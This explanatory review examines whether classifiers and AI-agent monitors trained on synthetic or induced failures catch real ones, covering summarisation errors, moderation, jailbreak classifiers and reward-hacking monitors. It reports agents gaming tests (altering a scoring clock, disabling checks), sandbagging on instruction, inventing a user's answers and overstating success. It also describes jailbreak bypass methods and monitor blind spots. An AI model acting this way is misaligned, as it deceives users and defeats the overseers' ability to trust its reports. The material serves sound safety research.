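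For each incident on the road, investigators would also need the test catalogue as it stood when the company released the software. If the catalogue did not include the situation, it had a coverage gap. If the car had passed a matching test, the simulation or the rule for passing was at fault. Waymo could start with the school-bus case by running the August 2025 release and the one before it on the school-bus tests it had at the time. If only the August release failed, the existing tests would have caught the problem, and Waymo either did not run them or did not act on the result. If both passed, the tests did not include the conditions that triggered the failure.

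## Do text classifiers trained on synthetic failures catch real ones?

Serious crashes of driverless cars are too rare for researchers to compare a detector trained on real crashes with one trained on simulated crashes. This kind of comparison is much easier with text, because language models make mistakes often and people can label them by hand. He et al. made such a comparison for programming bugs, and other researchers have made similar ones for false statements and harmful content.

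### False statements in summaries

Programs that summarise news articles sometimes state things that the article does not support. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021) tested whether a detector trained on artificial errors would catch such errors in two collections of articles. In XSum, the program learns to summarise a BBC article in one sentence, with the article's own first sentence as the model answer. In CNN/Daily Mail, the summaries are several sentences long and stay close to the article's wording.

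They made false summaries in two ways. First, they altered human-written summaries by rule, for example by swapping a name, number or pronoun for another, or by inserting "not". A sentence about Apple's new iPad might become one about the iPhone. Second, they had a paraphrasing model reword a summary, took its tenth-best attempt, and labeled any new information in it as false. They expected a model's poor paraphrases to contain the same sorts of mistake as a model's poor summaries.

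To find out which errors real summarisers make, Goyal and Durrett examined 100 XSum summaries by BART, a leading model at the time, and 50 CNN/Daily Mail summaries by ten models. They recorded whether each error concerned a name or number, an event, or some other noun phrase, and whether the model had garbled information from the article or added something that wasn't there. When both of them annotated the same 50 summaries, they agreed on what counted as an error only 74% of the time.

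On XSum, 60% of BART's errors were additions. On CNN/Daily Mail, only 14% of the summaries contained an error, and most of these errors garbled an event, often because the model had merged two sentences. One summary said two critically ill boys were in the US Virgin Islands, but they were in hospital after a trip there. The rule-based method produced almost no garbled events except by swapping pronouns.

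Goyal and Durrett then trained three kinds of detector on each set of errors. The table gives the range of their accuracy, with true and false summaries weighted equally so that guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | New synthetic errors | Real errors, CNN/Daily Mail | Real errors, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries altered by rule | 94–96% | 72–77% | 51–54% |
| Poor paraphrases | 91–98% | 64–72% | 52–54% |
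| 2,000 XSum summaries labelled by people | not tested | 56% at best | 66–79% |

On XSum, detectors that were almost perfect on synthetic errors did little better than guessing on real ones. Training on 2,000 labelled summaries helped far more than training on 40,000 or more synthetic ones, especially for the detector that could learn from labels showing which words were wrong.

The "correct" examples may have been part of the problem. Both methods assume that the reference summaries are true, but Goyal and Durrett cite earlier research that found about 75% of those in XSum to be unreliable. Training a detector on them would mean labelling many invented details as correct, and invented details are BART's most common error on XSum. The synthetic data worked better on CNN/Daily Mail, which has more reliable reference summaries, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of mislabelled examples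 from the effect of the mismatch between synthetic and real errors.

Real errors were sometimes worse training data than synthetic ones, though. On CNN/Daily Mail, the best detector trained on labelled XSum summaries reached 56%, while the best detector trained on synthetic errors reached 77%. Which model had written the summaries mattered less. Within XSum, detectors trained only on other models' summaries scored within three points of detectors also trained on summaries by the model under test. The kind of summary seems to determine the errors more than the model does, at least among models trained on the same data.

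Accuracy on synthetic errors was also a poor guide to when to stop training. For CNN/Daily Mail, it rose steadily while accuracy on real errors fluctuated, so a developer with only synthetic test data could easily stop at a bad point. Goyal and Durrett avoided this by using labelled real summaries to choose which version of each detector to keep, so even the CNN/Daily Mail results for synthetic training data relied on some real errors.

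### Finding rare harms in real traffic

Content moderation is also difficult because most kinds of harmful text are rare. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built the classifier behind its public moderation tool. In a sample of user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. Someone labelling random prompts would have to read nearly 6,000, on average, to find one hateful threat.

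OpenAI therefore began with synthetic text. It gave GPT-3, an early large language model, templates that specified details such as the narrator, the type of text, the writing level, and a random word to include. This produced enough examples to train both a first classifier and the people who would label real text.

Markov and colleagues trained three classifiers to measure what each source of data contributed. The first was trained on about 90,000 public texts, the second on those plus 69,000 synthetic texts, and the third on all of these plus 60,000 labelled texts from OpenAI's real traffic. They tested all three on real traffic. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, which summarise precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about the base rate.

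| Category | Public data | With synthetic data | With real traffic as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Hateful content | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Harassment | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Self-harm | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| Graphic violence | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.44 |

Although there was less real traffic than synthetic data, it improved the score more in seven of the eight categories tested. The comparison was uneven, though, because the synthetic texts were meant to correct particular weaknesses and probably included little about self-harm or graphic violence.

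One of those weaknesses was that early versions of the classifier labelled the phrase "black women" as hateful. Markov and colleagues wrote insulting templates and filled the subject with either a group of people or an object, such as a black blanket. The contrast taught the classifier that neither an insult nor the name of a group is hateful by itself. When they added this data, the score for hateful content rose from 0.42 to 0.55.

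Markov and colleagues had GPT-3 write twice as many examples as there were in the labelled training set, and labelled each one according to what the prompt had asked for. Adding these examples to the training data made the classifier worse. The team suspects that noise in the generated data caused this. For instance, if GPT-3 wrote something harmless when asked for something harmful, the label would be wrong.

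Real training text from other sources caused similar problems. The classifier gave high hate scores to text containing "#", probably because many of its hateful examples were short tweets. It also tended to flag the phrase "all immigrants", which appeared in 21 training examples, 17 of them harmful. Training text written by either people or programs can mislead a classifier in this way if a harmless feature often appears alongside harmful content.

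Training with unlabelled traffic corrected some of these differences. Markov and colleagues added 100,000 unlabelled texts from real use and penalised the classifier for representing them differently from the training texts. With public and synthetic training data, this raised the score from 0.09 to 0.30 for self-harm and from 0.09 to 0.51 for graphic violence. The method made much less difference for most categories once the training data included labelled traffic.

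To find more real examples of rare harms, OpenAI used *active learning*, in which the current classifier helps choose what people label next. The selection includes random texts, texts the classifier scores as likely to be harmful, and texts for which its predictions are least certain. In an experiment, Markov and colleagues started with a classifier trained on 6,000 public texts. They used it to score 500,000 texts from real traffic, chose about 2,000 to label, retrained the classifier, and repeated the process.

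About 40% of the texts chosen this way were harmful, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. Hateful threats made up 0.67% of the chosen texts and 0.03% of the random ones, or about 13 compared with at most one in a batch of 2,000. Training on the chosen texts also improved the classifier more in every category than training on random ones.

Active learning misses harms that the classifier confidently scores as safe, so these turn up only among the random texts. The texts it selects also can't be used to estimate how common each harm is, because selection changes the proportions, as it does in OpenAI's set of challenging prompts. But the selected failures do come from the deployment distribution, in real users' own words.

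### Real text from the wrong place

In *TOXICCHAT*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when the training data comes from somewhere other than the chatbot. They collected 10,166 opening messages that users had sent to Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, and found that about 7% were toxic. They then trained the same small language model on several existing datasets and on half of the new one, and tested it on messages from the other half. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low.

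| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw (online comments) | 57% | 19% | 28 |
| ToxiGen (machine-generated text) | 20% | 61% | 31 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse aimed at conversational AI) | 60% | 47% | 52 |
| ToxicChat (messages to Vicuna) | 76% | 69% | 72 |

This is evidence about distribution shift in general. It doesn't show that synthetic data is worse than real data, because most of the datasets that did poorly contain text by real people. Classifiers trained on the machine-generated ToxiGen and the human-written Jigsaw had similar F1 scores but made opposite errors. The Jigsaw classifier missed about four-fifths of the toxic messages, while about four-fifths of the ToxiGen classifier's flags were false.

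Lin and colleagues explain that people on social media usually state their views directly, whereas people using a chatbot ask questions and give instructions. A toxic request can therefore look polite. ConvAbuse, the best of the existing datasets, also had the setting closest to Vicuna's.

Some messages were *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The classifier trained on ToxiGen caught 80% of these and the one trained on ToxicChat caught 84%, but the ToxiGen classifier also flagged a great many harmless messages. No classifier trained on the other existing datasets caught more than 38%. Lin and colleagues measured precision only on messages that people had labelled. They left out thousands that an automated tool had scored as almost certainly harmless, so all the precision figures might be a little lower on the full traffic.

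Lin and colleagues also tested finished moderation tools. OpenAI's caught only 12% of the toxic messages, though 84% of the messages it flagged were toxic. OpenAI had trained its classifier partly on its own traffic, but Vicuna had different users, and Lin and colleagues defined toxicity differently. The low recall may also reflect a cautious threshold, since a tool that flags only the clearest cases raises few false alarms but misses many toxic messages.

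### Publicly reported failures

Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *RealHarm*. They reviewed over 700 reported incidents involving AI systems and kept 68 conversations in which a chatbot had harmed, or could have harmed, the organisation that deployed it. They made a safe version of each conversation by rewriting the chatbot's replies. They then ran ten moderation systems on both sets, and asked three general-purpose language models to act as moderators.

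| System | Failures flagged, of 68 | Safe versions flagged, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 5 |

The table shows counts because the percentages that Le Jeune and colleagues label false positive rates are the share of flags that were wrong. They report 40% for LLM Guard because 35 of its 87 flags were wrong. Its actual false positive rate was 51%, since it flagged 35 of the 68 safe conversations.

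The specialised systems did poorly partly because they were designed to detect other problems. Misinformation was the most common problem, at more than a third of the incidents, and a filter for hate and violence cannot detect that a chatbot has invented a discount. Le Jeune and colleagues attribute 76% of the incidents to flaws in the model and only 15% to deliberate abuse. A classifier trained only on generated attacks would therefore be prepared for a small part of this collection, however realistic the attacks were.

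The general-purpose models had an advantage because their instructions listed the collection's ten failure types and they could consider the whole conversation. They may also have seen some of the incidents in training, since the collection includes widely reported cases such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay from 2016. Their results suggest that telling a moderator what to look for helps, but the same models would probably do worse on new failures.

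The results for harmless cases are even harder to generalise. GPT-4o drafted the safe replies and the researchers edited them, so the collection pairs natural failures with synthetic harmless cases. Many harmless conversations in ordinary traffic look nothing like corrected versions of publicised incidents. Le Jeune and colleagues also caution that 68 publicly reported incidents are too few and too selective to serve as a quantitative benchmark. Almost 90% of them mainly damaged the organisation's reputation, as one would expect of failures that became news.

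### Classifiers trained on generated attacks

The best evidence for synthetic training data comes from Anthropic's safeguards against requests for help with weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without the usual restrictions wrote requests and answers of both kinds. The researchers then used programs to translate and paraphrase this text, disguise it with known jailbreaks, and generate new attacks. They added harmless text from contractors and trained one classifier to check users' requests and another to check the model's answers.

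In an automated test, the protected model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that were not in the classifiers' training data, up from 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Human red-teamers, who could win up to $15,000, spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an earlier prototype. None found a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets detailed answers to most forbidden questions in an area. But the prototype refused far more harmless requests than the later version, so neither version had been shown to both withstand human red-teaming and refuse few harmless requests.

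In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured both for each of four systems. They counted an attack as a serious bypass if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Serious bypasses | Red-team queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
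| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one for suspicious cases | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Classifiers trained mainly on artificial attacks performed well against the red-teamers. The red-teamers' attacks are still synthetic failures, because Anthropic paid people to attempt them. But they resemble what a hostile stranger would try much more closely than a generated test set does, because the red-teamers could adapt to whatever the classifiers blocked.

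The differences between the newer systems are too small to rank them. If the last system were as easy to bypass as the third, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 serious bypasses on average, and one or none about half the time. The results also depend on who is attacking. No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

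The first system in the table had a weakness that more training examples might not have fixed. Attackers scattered a forbidden request through a long piece of computer code and told the model to reassemble it, or had the model replace the names of chemicals with innocent words. A classifier that reads only the answer may be unable to tell that those words stand for chemicals, so Cunningham and colleagues gave the classifier both the request and the answer. The failures that people found were useful here mainly because they showed that the classifier lacked information.

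The 0.05% for the last system is the share of all requests that the classifier would have refused, rightly or wrongly, in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 beginning in December 2025. The false positive rate therefore can't be much higher. But genuine requests for help with weapons are presumably rare too, so most of the refusals may still be mistaken, as with the bug detectors. The refusal rate also doesn't measure how many real attackers got through.

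Cunningham and colleagues used real data as well as synthetic data. In most of their comparisons, they set the threshold so that a classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. This is a simple way to use real data even when there are no real failures to learn from. They also suggest that training data closer to real traffic could improve the classifiers further.

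### False alarms by design

A low false positive rate is easier to achieve if the forbidden content is easy to separate from ordinary requests. Anthropic's classifiers for its more capable model, Claude Fable 5, blocked much more. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked and passed to a less capable model. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that fewer than 5% of Fable sessions involved such a switch. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many requests and the Fable classifiers covered more subjects.

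Most of the false alarms in biology were deliberate. Anthropic judged that missing a dangerous request would be much worse than blocking a harmless one, so it had the classifier flag a wide "safety margin" of requests that were probably harmless. It later rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier on new data made from those rules. In Anthropic's own tests, this reduced the number of biology questions passed to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but doesn't give a detection rate.

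The cybersecurity classifier had the opposite problem. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic trained a new classifier to block it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic already knew about this attack, so the 99% figure is little evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one. Anthropic also considered the original bypass minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

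### When synthetic training data works

Training on harder examples doesn't necessarily make a model better at ordinary ones. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions either in the usual way or while trying to fool a model. Models trained on the questions meant to fool a model usually did better on other such questions, but worse on a varied set of other tests. Because the assignment was random, differences between the two groups of workers are unlikely to explain the result.

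This helps explain why generated attacks worked for Anthropic. Real attacks on its classifiers are also deliberate attempts to fool a model, so the two have the same kind of cause. No one was trying to fool the summarisers that Goyal and Durrett studied. BART's errors came from how it had learned to summarise, and swapping names in a correct summary does not reproduce that process.

It also matters whether developers can say in advance what the failure looks like. Anthropic decides which chemistry questions to forbid, so it can have a model write examples that fit the definition. Someone building a detector for false summaries knows that they contradict or go beyond the article, but has to guess how. The paraphrasing method was meant to avoid this guessing by letting a model make the mistakes, but it worked no better on XSum than swapping words, perhaps because a model makes different mistakes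 when paraphrasing than when summarizing.

Even when developers can define the failure precisely, they need realistic harmless cases. Real traffic is plentiful and nearly all harmless, so developers can use it to set a threshold without labelling much of it. OpenAI's classifier improved with unlabelled traffic, and He and colleagues' bug detector raised far fewer false alarms after training on mostly clean code; neither improvement required more real failures.

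Real failures are most useful for testing. A test on 100 of them would estimate the share that a detector catches to within about 10 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a detector that catches half of them from one that catches 90%. Goyal and Durrett's XSum detectors would have failed such a test, despite scoring over 90% on synthetic errors. The 100 cases should come from the system and users that the detector will serve, and at least some should be sampled at random, because cases selected by an existing detector will leave out the failures it misses.

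## Do monitors tested on induced misbehaviour catch unprompted misbehaviour?

A hundred real failures would be enough for a rough test of a text classifier, but developers of AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by running commands and reading the results) struggle to find that many serious ones. METR's MALT collection, released in October 2025, contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models and 403 tasks. Besides the 103 natural cases of reward hacking, METR found 32 unprompted cases of models giving up with plenty of resources left. It found no natural sandbagging, so it added 1,505 runs in which it told models to sandbag in various ways.

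METR also tried to prompt models to reward hack, but this did not work very well. MALT's reward hacking is therefore natural and its sandbagging is induced, so the collection can't show directly whether a monitor that catches induced cases of a behaviour also catches natural ones.

METR's monitors were language models that rated each transcript from 0 to 10. A monitor's AUROC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen bad run a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, and guessing gives 0.5. The best monitors reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a false positive rate of 5%, which produces about as many false alarms as METR's staff could review during an evaluation, these monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

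The monitors did better on the natural cases, but this may have little to do with how METR obtained them. Reward hacking usually leaves evidence in the code, while some of the sandbagging shows up only in the model's written reasoning. When METR hid the reasoning, the monitors' scores fell for sandbagging but barely changed for reward hacking. METR had also found some of the 103 natural cases with a model's help, which probably makes those cases easier for other models to catch.

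METR edited the induced runs to remove mentions of the instructions, and put the reasoning from every other run through the same process so that signs of editing would not reveal which runs were induced. In one run, the edit changed "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task", which hid the instruction but left the plan to sabotage explicit.

All the sandbagging runs in MALT came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which followed the instructions more reliably than the other models METR tried. A classifier trained on MALT could therefore learn to recognise Claude's style instead of the sandbagging itself. METR's own monitors avoid this problem because they were given only written instructions and weren't trained on these runs.

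METR considers a good score on MALT neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks. A monitor with a good score could still miss a model that sandbags by imitating a weaker one, which a developer might notice only by comparing the model's results across many tasks. A good score isn't necessary because some of MALT's labels cover behaviour that may be harmless, such as reasoning about what a task is meant to test.

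Monitors can also miss cheating that a person would find obvious. In one run, METR asked an agent to make a program faster. The agent instead altered the clock used for scoring, so that its program seemed to finish in a thousandth of the time. It described the trick in a code comment, but the monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 and credited the agent with legitimate improvements.

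### The same tasks without permission to cheat

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison because it uses the same model, kind of task and labelling method for prompted and unprompted cheating. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had up to three attempts at each programming problem and saw the test results after each one. It could edit the tests as well as its own solution in one version of the task, but the tests were locked in the other.

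The prompts encouraged cheating. When the tests were editable, the prompt told the model that its only goal was to make them pass "by any means necessary". When the tests were locked, the prompt said that a program that only printed the expected answers would count as a success. Jiang and colleagues trained several probes on the resulting runs. Some used the model's activations while it wrote its code, and others used its activations after a fixed exchange in which a user asks whether the model responded truthfully and the model answers yes.

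They then removed the permissive wording and applied six of these probes without retraining. They set each probe's threshold at the level that had flagged 1% of the honest runs in the original test set.

| | Locked tests | Editable tests |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with cheating, permissive prompt | 22% | 16% |
| Runs with cheating, permissive wording removed | 0.9% (37 of 4,000) | 19.5% (593 of 3,040) |
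| Unprompted cheating caught | 70–86% | 76–96% |
| Honest runs flagged | 0.1–0.4% | 1.5–3.0% |

The model rarely cheated without permission when the tests were locked, but when it could edit them, it cheated about as often without permission as with it. Being able to edit the tests therefore seems to have mattered more than having permission to cheat. The runs with editable tests are not entirely natural, since the prompt still made passing the tests the model's only goal.

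This is good evidence that training on prompted cheating can work, though the probes were less sensitive to unprompted cheating. Across both versions of the task, the two probes that used the question about truthfulness caught 91% to 93% of the prompted cheating. They caught 85% of the unprompted cheating with editable tests, but only 70% and 78% with locked tests. The locked-test figures are imprecise because the 37 cases came from just ten problems.

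The threshold may explain part of the loss with locked tests. Honest runs scored lower without the permissive wording, so a threshold meant to flag 1% of them flagged at most 0.4%. The probes still ranked nearly all the cheating above the honest runs, with AUROCs of 0.97 or higher. A developer could lower the threshold until the probe flagged 1% of ordinary runs again, and would probably catch more of the cheating. This would require no new examples of failure, as when Anthropic used real conversations to set its classifiers' thresholds.

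Changing the type of cheating lowered the probes' performance more. When Jiang and colleagues left test tampering out of the training data, the probes' AUROC for it was only 0.76 to 0.82. When they left out types of cheating within the solution itself, the AUROC for those stayed at 0.99. They also tried two probes on different programming tasks with a built-in temptation to cheat. One scored 0.92 and the other 0.63, although the second had looked better in the original setting.

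A detector's performance also depends on whether failed attempts to cheat count as misbehaviour. For example, an agent may delete one failing test but still fail another, so it gains nothing by cheating. Jiang and colleagues trained some detectors to flag only successful cheating, with failed attempts labelled as harmless. When agents could edit the tests, most of these detectors had AUROCs well below 0.5 for cheating in general, meaning they tended to rate it as less suspicious than honest work. Detectors trained to flag all attempts scored about 0.95 or higher. Developers who want to catch unprompted cheating early should probably label failed attempts as cheating too, because a model may try to cheat before it can do so successfully.

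### Cheating added to real transcripts

Another approach is to take an honest transcript and insert the misbehaviour. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Aligning Autoresearch* to build HackBench, which tests whether monitors can find reward hacking in long machine-learning research projects. They first looked for natural cases, but agents rarely hacked when told not to. The hacks that did occur were of only a few types, such as making up results or reporting only the best of several runs. HackBench contains 41 transcripts with natural hacks and 128 with injected ones.

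To make an injected case, a language model picks a type of hack from a list and adds the commands to carry it out. One type adds the held-out test data to the training data. The model then updates any later output that the new commands would have changed. Two other models check that the result is consistent and counts as reward hacking, and people decide when the two disagree.

Injecting a hack into the transcript of an honest run keeps the length and clutter of a real project, which a transcript written from scratch might lack. But nothing in the agent's earlier work led up to the hack. An agent that cheats unprompted may do so after repeated failures, and may then change its later work to fit the false result. An injected hack could be easier for a monitor to spot because it doesn't fit the work around it, or harder because that work looks innocent.

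Monitors had to identify the exact commands that made up the hack. The median transcript has 264 commands, and only one is part of a hack. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, had an average F1 score of 64.9. GLM-5.2, which wrote the injected hacks, had the lowest at 32.3.

These averages combine injected and natural hacks, and three-quarters of the transcripts are injected, so the averages are weak evidence of how well a monitor catches natural hacks. A monitor that scored 70 on injected hacks and 49 on natural hacks would average 64.9, and so would one that scored 60 and 80. The two monitors would support opposite conclusions about whether injected hacks are a fair test.

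The natural set is also selective. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to screen transcripts for possible hacks before people checked them, so the set excludes any hacks the model missed. This could favour GPT-5.6 Sol on the natural cases, since it was one of the eight monitors they tested. HackBench also has no transcripts without a hack, so it can't measure how often a monitor would flag an honest project.

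### Transcripts written from scratch

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, had Claude Opus 4.5 write entire transcripts, including the user's messages and the agent's tool outputs. Their benchmark, TRACE (unrelated to the car crash reconstruction system of the same name), has 268 transcripts with a hack and 249 without, and covers 54 types of hack. The model searched the web for real incidents for inspiration, and they told it to write cheating that emerges gradually and is hard to spot. Three software engineers then reviewed the transcripts and accepted about 81% of them.

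The best monitor, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 45% when it read one transcript at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Monitors were much better at detecting tampering with tests than at detecting hacks that can be recognised only by understanding what the user wanted. They also tended not to flag a hack if the user in the transcript had accepted the result. Real users may well accept a result without noticing the hack, so this weakness is worth checking for in real transcripts.

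TRACE is most useful for showing developers which types of hack a monitor handles badly, because it covers many that a search of real transcripts might take years to find. But its scores don't predict how much natural misbehaviour a monitor would catch. The mix of types comes from the researchers' list, and nearly half the transcripts are harmless ones that a model wrote to resemble particular hacks. Some low scores may also reflect disagreement about what counts as cheating. The list includes excessive comments and needlessly tangled code, and monitors often treated poor solutions as bad engineering rather than cheating.

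The engineers gave the transcripts an average of 2.96 out of 3 for realism. This rating measures whether they found the situations plausible, which is a weaker test than telling the transcripts apart from real ones. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how easily staged coding sessions can be distinguished from real use. Staged tests for reward hacking scored 4.6% on its realism scale, and supplying real system prompts, tools and codebases raised this to 32.8%. A model that notices that a session is staged may also behave differently, which is a separate problem from whether a monitor can recognise what it does.

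### What agents do in real coding sessions

In August 2026, researchers published a study of 8,600 real coding sessions from a public dataset and from their own work. They looked for agents that overstated their success or weakened a check on their work. They counted a case as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. In the public dataset, 1.8% of sessions contained a severe overstatement and 1.9% a severe weakening of checks.

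In one session, an agent had to ask the user a series of design questions and record the answers for other agents to follow. The question tool was broken and returned sixteen blank replies. After each one, the agent stated in its reasoning that the user had chosen a particular option. It wrote these invented choices into a file as the user's decisions, and the confused user then asked where the answers had come from. In another session, an agent switched off an automatic check on some test files because that was quicker than fixing the errors.

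These cases look very different from MALT's induced runs, in which the model often writes that it wants to sabotage the task. The agent that invented the user's choices never mentioned a wish to deceive anyone. To catch it, a monitor has to compare what the agent wrote with the blank replies. Omissions are even harder to catch. If an agent reports that all tests passed but never ran them, no single line of the transcript looks false, and the monitor has to check the whole session to find that no tests were run.

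The contrast suggests that a monitor tested mainly on open sabotage has barely been tested on a failure that real users meet. It doesn't prove that induced sandbagging is unlike natural sandbagging, of which METR has no examples, because the contrast is partly between two different behaviours. Sandbagging is deliberate by definition, whereas an agent can overstate its success through carelessness.

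The rates depend on the judgement of Claude Opus 5, which read each session with detailed instructions. A second model challenged the cases it had marked as severe, which should remove many false alarms but can't recover cases that the first model missed. The users were also not a random sample. Almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks came from one person, whose sessions had unusually explicit rules about code review.

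Suppose a monitor for severe overstatement performed as well as METR's best monitor on reward hacking, catching 87% of cases with a false positive rate of 5%. At a rough rate of 1.8%, 180 of every 10,000 sessions would contain a severe case. The monitor would flag 157 of these and 491 other sessions, so only about a quarter of its flags would be correct.

At the same 1.8% rate, a developer building a natural test would have to screen about 5,600 sessions to find 100 severe cases. That is feasible for a company with many users, as long as people also read a random sample of the sessions that the screening model passed as harmless.

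### Probes and very long inputs

A monitor can also fail because real inputs are longer than those in its training data. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the model wrote at most 600 tokens (words or pieces of words) in each of its three attempts. The median HackBench transcript is over a million characters long.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Google DeepMind. Their probes detect users' requests for help with cyberattacks, not misbehaviour by the model, but long inputs should pose a similar difficulty for both. They trained most of the probes on short prompts because including long ones made training 22 times as expensive. To test the probes, they hid harmful requests in large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts they used for comparison averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

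| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages the scores of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average (attention) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Uses the highest-scoring tokens (MultiMax) | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Uses the highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

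The first two probes looked adequate on short attacks but missed nearly all the long ones, because they averaged scores across the whole prompt. Suppose a probe gives each harmful token a score of 10 and each harmless token −1, and flags a prompt if the average is above zero. A harmful request of 100 tokens followed by 100 harmless ones averages 4.5, so the probe flags it. If the same request appears among 900,000 harmless tokens, the average is almost exactly −1 and the probe misses it.

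Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but causes false alarms. If one harmless token in 100,000 gets a high score, a harmless 1,000-token prompt has about a 1% chance of containing such a token, and a harmless 900,000-token prompt almost certainly contains one. Averaging over ten tokens at a time is a compromise that reduces the effect of one stray token while still letting a harmful passage stand out.

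Kramár and colleagues chose the ten-token probe for further work, and their findings helped Google deploy probes in Gemini. Other differences between training and use remained a problem. The chosen probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, even though its training data included such attacks. It also missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as part of a story. The long attacks are also synthetic, so the results show that the probe can handle long inputs but don't show how many real attackers it would catch.

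A probe design that handles long prompts may not help with unfamiliar tasks. Jiang and colleagues' probe based on MultiMax scored only 0.63 on the unfamiliar programming tasks. The probe that scored 0.92 used a weighted average, which had failed on Google's long prompts.

### Models trained to misbehave

Some researchers train a model to misbehave instead of telling it to, usually by *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The prompt then needs no instruction to misbehave, which removes one obvious clue for a monitor, but the training can leave others.

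Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models that earlier projects had fine-tuned for narrow purposes. Some had learned false facts, some gave bad advice, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. The researchers ran each model and its pre-fine-tuning version on random web text and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They averaged this difference over 10,000 texts, using only the first five tokens of each.

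The difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the text was unrelated to it. When the researchers translated the difference into words for a model trained on false facts about baking, "Culinary" ranked first. When they added the difference to the activations of the cat-loving model and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about cat coffee.

They then gave a GPT-5 agent this information and asked it to work out what each model had learned. When the agent could ask each model up to five questions, it identified the general purpose of 91% of the models. Without the activation differences, it identified only 39%, even with 50 questions.

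Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this kind. Narrow training probably leaves one because all its examples share a theme, so the model learns to represent that theme all the time. A detector tested on narrowly trained models could score well by detecting the narrow training, and then fail on a model that had learned the same behaviour along with thousands of other things.

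Minder and colleagues did not measure how much this inflates the scores of misbehaviour monitors. Their method also needs a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, which an ordinary monitor doesn't use. But the risk is clear when a test compares two versions of a model. Jiang and colleagues describe an earlier detector of reward hacking whose training labels recorded only whether a run came from a model trained to hack or from a control. Such a detector can succeed by telling the two models apart. Jiang and colleagues avoided this by labelling what happened in each run and using runs from only one model.

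Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data makes the traces much weaker. One part of unrelated text to ten parts of fine-tuning data had a large effect, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer reliably identify what the model had learned. However, the model may also learn the intended behaviour less well. In one small Llama model, the traces almost disappeared at the one-to-ten ratio, but the false beliefs also became weaker.

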